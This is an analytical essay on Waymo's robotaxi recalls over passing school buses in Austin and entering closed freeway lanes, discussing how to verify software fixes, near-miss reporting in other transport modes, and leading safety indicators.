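Rules based on the type of change work only if someone recognises in advance that the change matters. The fault behind the 12 citations came from a new way of predicting what other road users intend to do. An engineer classifying that change would have had little reason to connect it with school buses.

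### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and stay stopped until the flashing ends. Waymo explained why its cars did not always do so in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on the NHTSA form that manufacturers use to describe a defect. The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a change in prediction, the software sometimes wrongly classified a waiting Waymo as being in a bus's way, and the car drove on.

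| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the faulty release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a bus and then passes it, the first known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a fix outside its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all 3,067 affected cars in stages |
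| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| 12 January 2026 | A remote assistant wrongly tells a car that a bus has no active signals |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked |

Waymo's own monitoring picked up the first case, but engineers identified the fault only in October, while investigating a rise in such events. The fix was complete eight weeks after the first case, which is quick for a car recall but slow for a fault that could endanger children crossing the road.

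Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses. In a letter that NHTSA published, the Austin school district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The rollout lasted until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may not have had the fix yet. But by late January Waymo had received at least four violations since the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

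The case on 12 January had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on a five-lane road. The car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Michigan answered "No". The car then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

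The November update changed how the software weighed blocking a bus against waiting for it, so it could not have prevented a person from giving a wrong answer. Waymo had fixed one cause, but the school district cared about the behaviour, whatever its cause. A possible safeguard is for the car to ignore a person's "No" whenever its own cameras detect an extended stop arm. A false detection could then leave the car stuck behind a parked bus, but that seems acceptable.

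Waymo replied that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week without a collision and that its performance is "superior to human drivers". It added that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year. Over 36 school weeks, that is about 280 a week, so Waymo's 1.5 a week would be roughly 0.5% of the total. Its cars would have done better than human drivers during those weeks only if they made up more than 0.5% of the traffic. If Waymo had 200 cars in a city with a million vehicles, and each drove ten times as far as a private car, its share would be about 0.2%. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, but it is reason enough to ask Waymo for the data behind its claim.

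### How to tell whether the fix worked

A company can check a fix by applying the zero-failure rule to the old fault rate. The rate in Austin was 1.5 violations a week, so two school weeks without a violation would show with 95% confidence that it had fallen (3 ÷ 1.5). Showing that it had fallen by at least 90% would take 20 such weeks. Waymo validated the update before release, but the Austin cases after the rollout showed within weeks that the problem remained.

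The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* put the number of cars involved at 2,895. NHTSA opened its recall query almost a year after the fix because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. That is weaker evidence against the fix than it sounds, because the fault ran for only two months before the fix and the cars have since driven through about nine months of term. If they had passed ten buses a month before the fix and three a month afterwards, the rate would have fallen by 70%, yet 27 of the 47 incidents would have come after the fix. A recall remedy that left 30% of the fault in place would still be inadequate.

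Waymo said in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March, a period that covers about 20 school weeks. Given Austin's old rate, that would be good evidence of a 90% reduction, provided that cameras and police still catch violations and that Waymo hasn't just kept its cars away from buses.

If the violations stopped only in March, though, the November update did not stop them, but later work may have. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Waymo collected data on the district's buses in December 2025, apparently to improve how its cars recognise the signals. A district official told the newspaper that human drivers tend not to reoffend once ticketed, whereas "The Waymos were not learning". This was a fair description of the winter but may no longer be true.

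### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's second repeated fault involved construction zones. The first two rows of the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The other rows come from two press accounts of the next recall, Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a translated Reuters story.

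| Date in 2026 | Entries into closed freeway lanes | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, past ramp closure signs in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved its awareness of closures |
| 18 May | 7, between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and recalled 3,871 cars |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on 6 November |
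| 9 November | 3, into lanes closed with cones | Stopped freeway rides everywhere and recalled 4,488 cars |

Each response addressed earlier failures but did not prevent the next one. The June software update was the most thorough. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, four days before the last cars received the update. Holt (2026) reported the return of the service in late July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

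Waymo's cars entered closures 13 times in 38 days in spring and 11 times in 40 days in autumn. The rate per mile may have improved, because Waymo had more cars by autumn and had added freeways in Austin, but it has not published its freeway mileage. Even so, the update did not remove the fault. The reported autumn entries begin only on 1 October. If there were none from July to September, perhaps because the cars met fewer or easier closures, a check at the end of summer would have passed the fix. A period without entries is useful evidence only if engineers know how many closures the cars met.

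The entries also came in groups, because cars with the same software make the same mistake in the same place. Seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May alone. This makes a software fault worse than the same number of human errors, but if something alerts the company after the first car enters a closure, the whole fleet can avoid that stretch of road within minutes.

On 5 November three driverless Waymo cars entered a closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News, the DMV will lift the restriction once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. Potter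 (2026) noted in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes did not prevent the ban.

In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, Waymo describes the recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", and Potter quotes the company calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It is hard to accept that they were largely isolated, given 24 entries in seven months and two earlier rounds of fixes.

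At the end of November the remedy was still in development, and the cars were being kept off freeways in the meantime. Waymo did something similar in a recall after a car drove onto a flooded road. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) acknowledges that recall.

Waymo is still testing on freeways with human specialists at the wheel. If those cars cover a twentieth of the previous freeway mileage, the old fault would appear about once every ten weeks. It would then take about 30 weeks without an entry just to show that the rate had fallen. Road agencies publish planned closures, so Waymo could check the fix much faster by sending supervised cars past them, at night and in rain as well as in good conditions.

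### Events without a crash

Crash counts include neither the 24 freeway entries nor the school bus violations that Waymo traced to its software fault, because none involved a collision. If one freeway entry in 1,000 ended with a car hitting a road worker, then at two entries a week this would happen about once in ten years, or once in two years with a fleet five times larger. A serious fault could therefore exist for years before it appeared in crash data.

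The US reporting order for automated cars covers crashes, so NHTSA may learn of other problems from sources such as the press. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as the reason for opening the first school bus investigation. By contrast, a mandatory crash report prompted the investigation into a Waymo that hit a child near a school in January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). Other modes of transport collect far more information about events in which nobody was hurt.

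| Mode | Harmless events that get reported | Who receives the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Near collisions, runway incursions, and failures that could have endangered an aircraft | The national authority, within 72 hours in the EU |
| Rail | Signals passed at danger, broken rails, and signalling faults that wrongly show a clear line | National safety authorities, which the EU requires to track them as precursors to accidents |
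| Shipping | Hazardous situations on board | Mainly the shipping company, under its own safety management system |
| Automated cars, UN Regulation 185 | Depends on how the manufacturer and authority apply the monitoring requirements | The approval authority |

A train passing a red signal is the closest match to a robotaxi in a closed lane. Railways record every such event, even when the train stops a few metres later and no other train is near, because the same mistake could, with bad luck, cause a collision. Reporting is weaker in shipping. Governments must investigate very serious casualties, such as deaths and lost ships, but much of the information about near misses stays with the companies.

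Regulation 185's monitoring requirements go further than the American order. How useful they are will depend on which events must be reported and how soon. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles broadly require prompt reports only for collisions with injuries or significant damage, and leave most other events to periodic reports. With yearly reports, an authority would have learned of the school bus fault months after Waymo's update.

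Aviation also protects people who report their own mistakes. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots and controllers since 1976, because many errors would otherwise remain unknown. Robotaxis record nearly everything they do, so errors can be found without anyone reporting them, but the company holds the recordings.

California has started to collect evidence about rule breaking in another way. Police can now cite the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The same package of rules expands the data that companies must report, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains. Citations still depend on an officer or camera being present.

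### Measures that could give early warning

Leading indicators are measures that change before accidents happen. In 2021 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, proposed several for automated cars, including traffic violations that police could cite and breaches of a minimum gap to other road users. The safety performance indicators in UL 4600 serve the same purpose. The two Waymo cases give an idea of which measures would have helped.

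| Measure | What it could have revealed | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| School buses passed with signals on, per 1,000 encounters | The fault in the August 2025 release | The car may misread the signals |
| Closed lanes entered, per 1,000 closures passed | The return of the freeway fault in October 2026 | A car that fails to recognise a closure does not record one |
| Wrong answers from remote staff, per 1,000 requests | The risk behind the January 2026 case | Someone must check the answers afterwards |
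| Gaps shorter than the safe following distance | Neither case | Covers only conflicts with other road users |

The weakness in the first two rows is the most serious, because a perception fault can also prevent the company's own monitoring from detecting it. Engineers need a second source of data that does not depend on the car's perception. In Austin, the cameras on the school buses provided it. For freeways, engineers could compare each car's route with the road agency's list of closures.

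Each measure also needs to be paired with a second one that gets worse if the company overreacts. If Waymo counted only buses passed illegally, the easiest way to improve the figure would be to stop for every bus, so it would also need to count how often its cars hold up buses that are not loading children.
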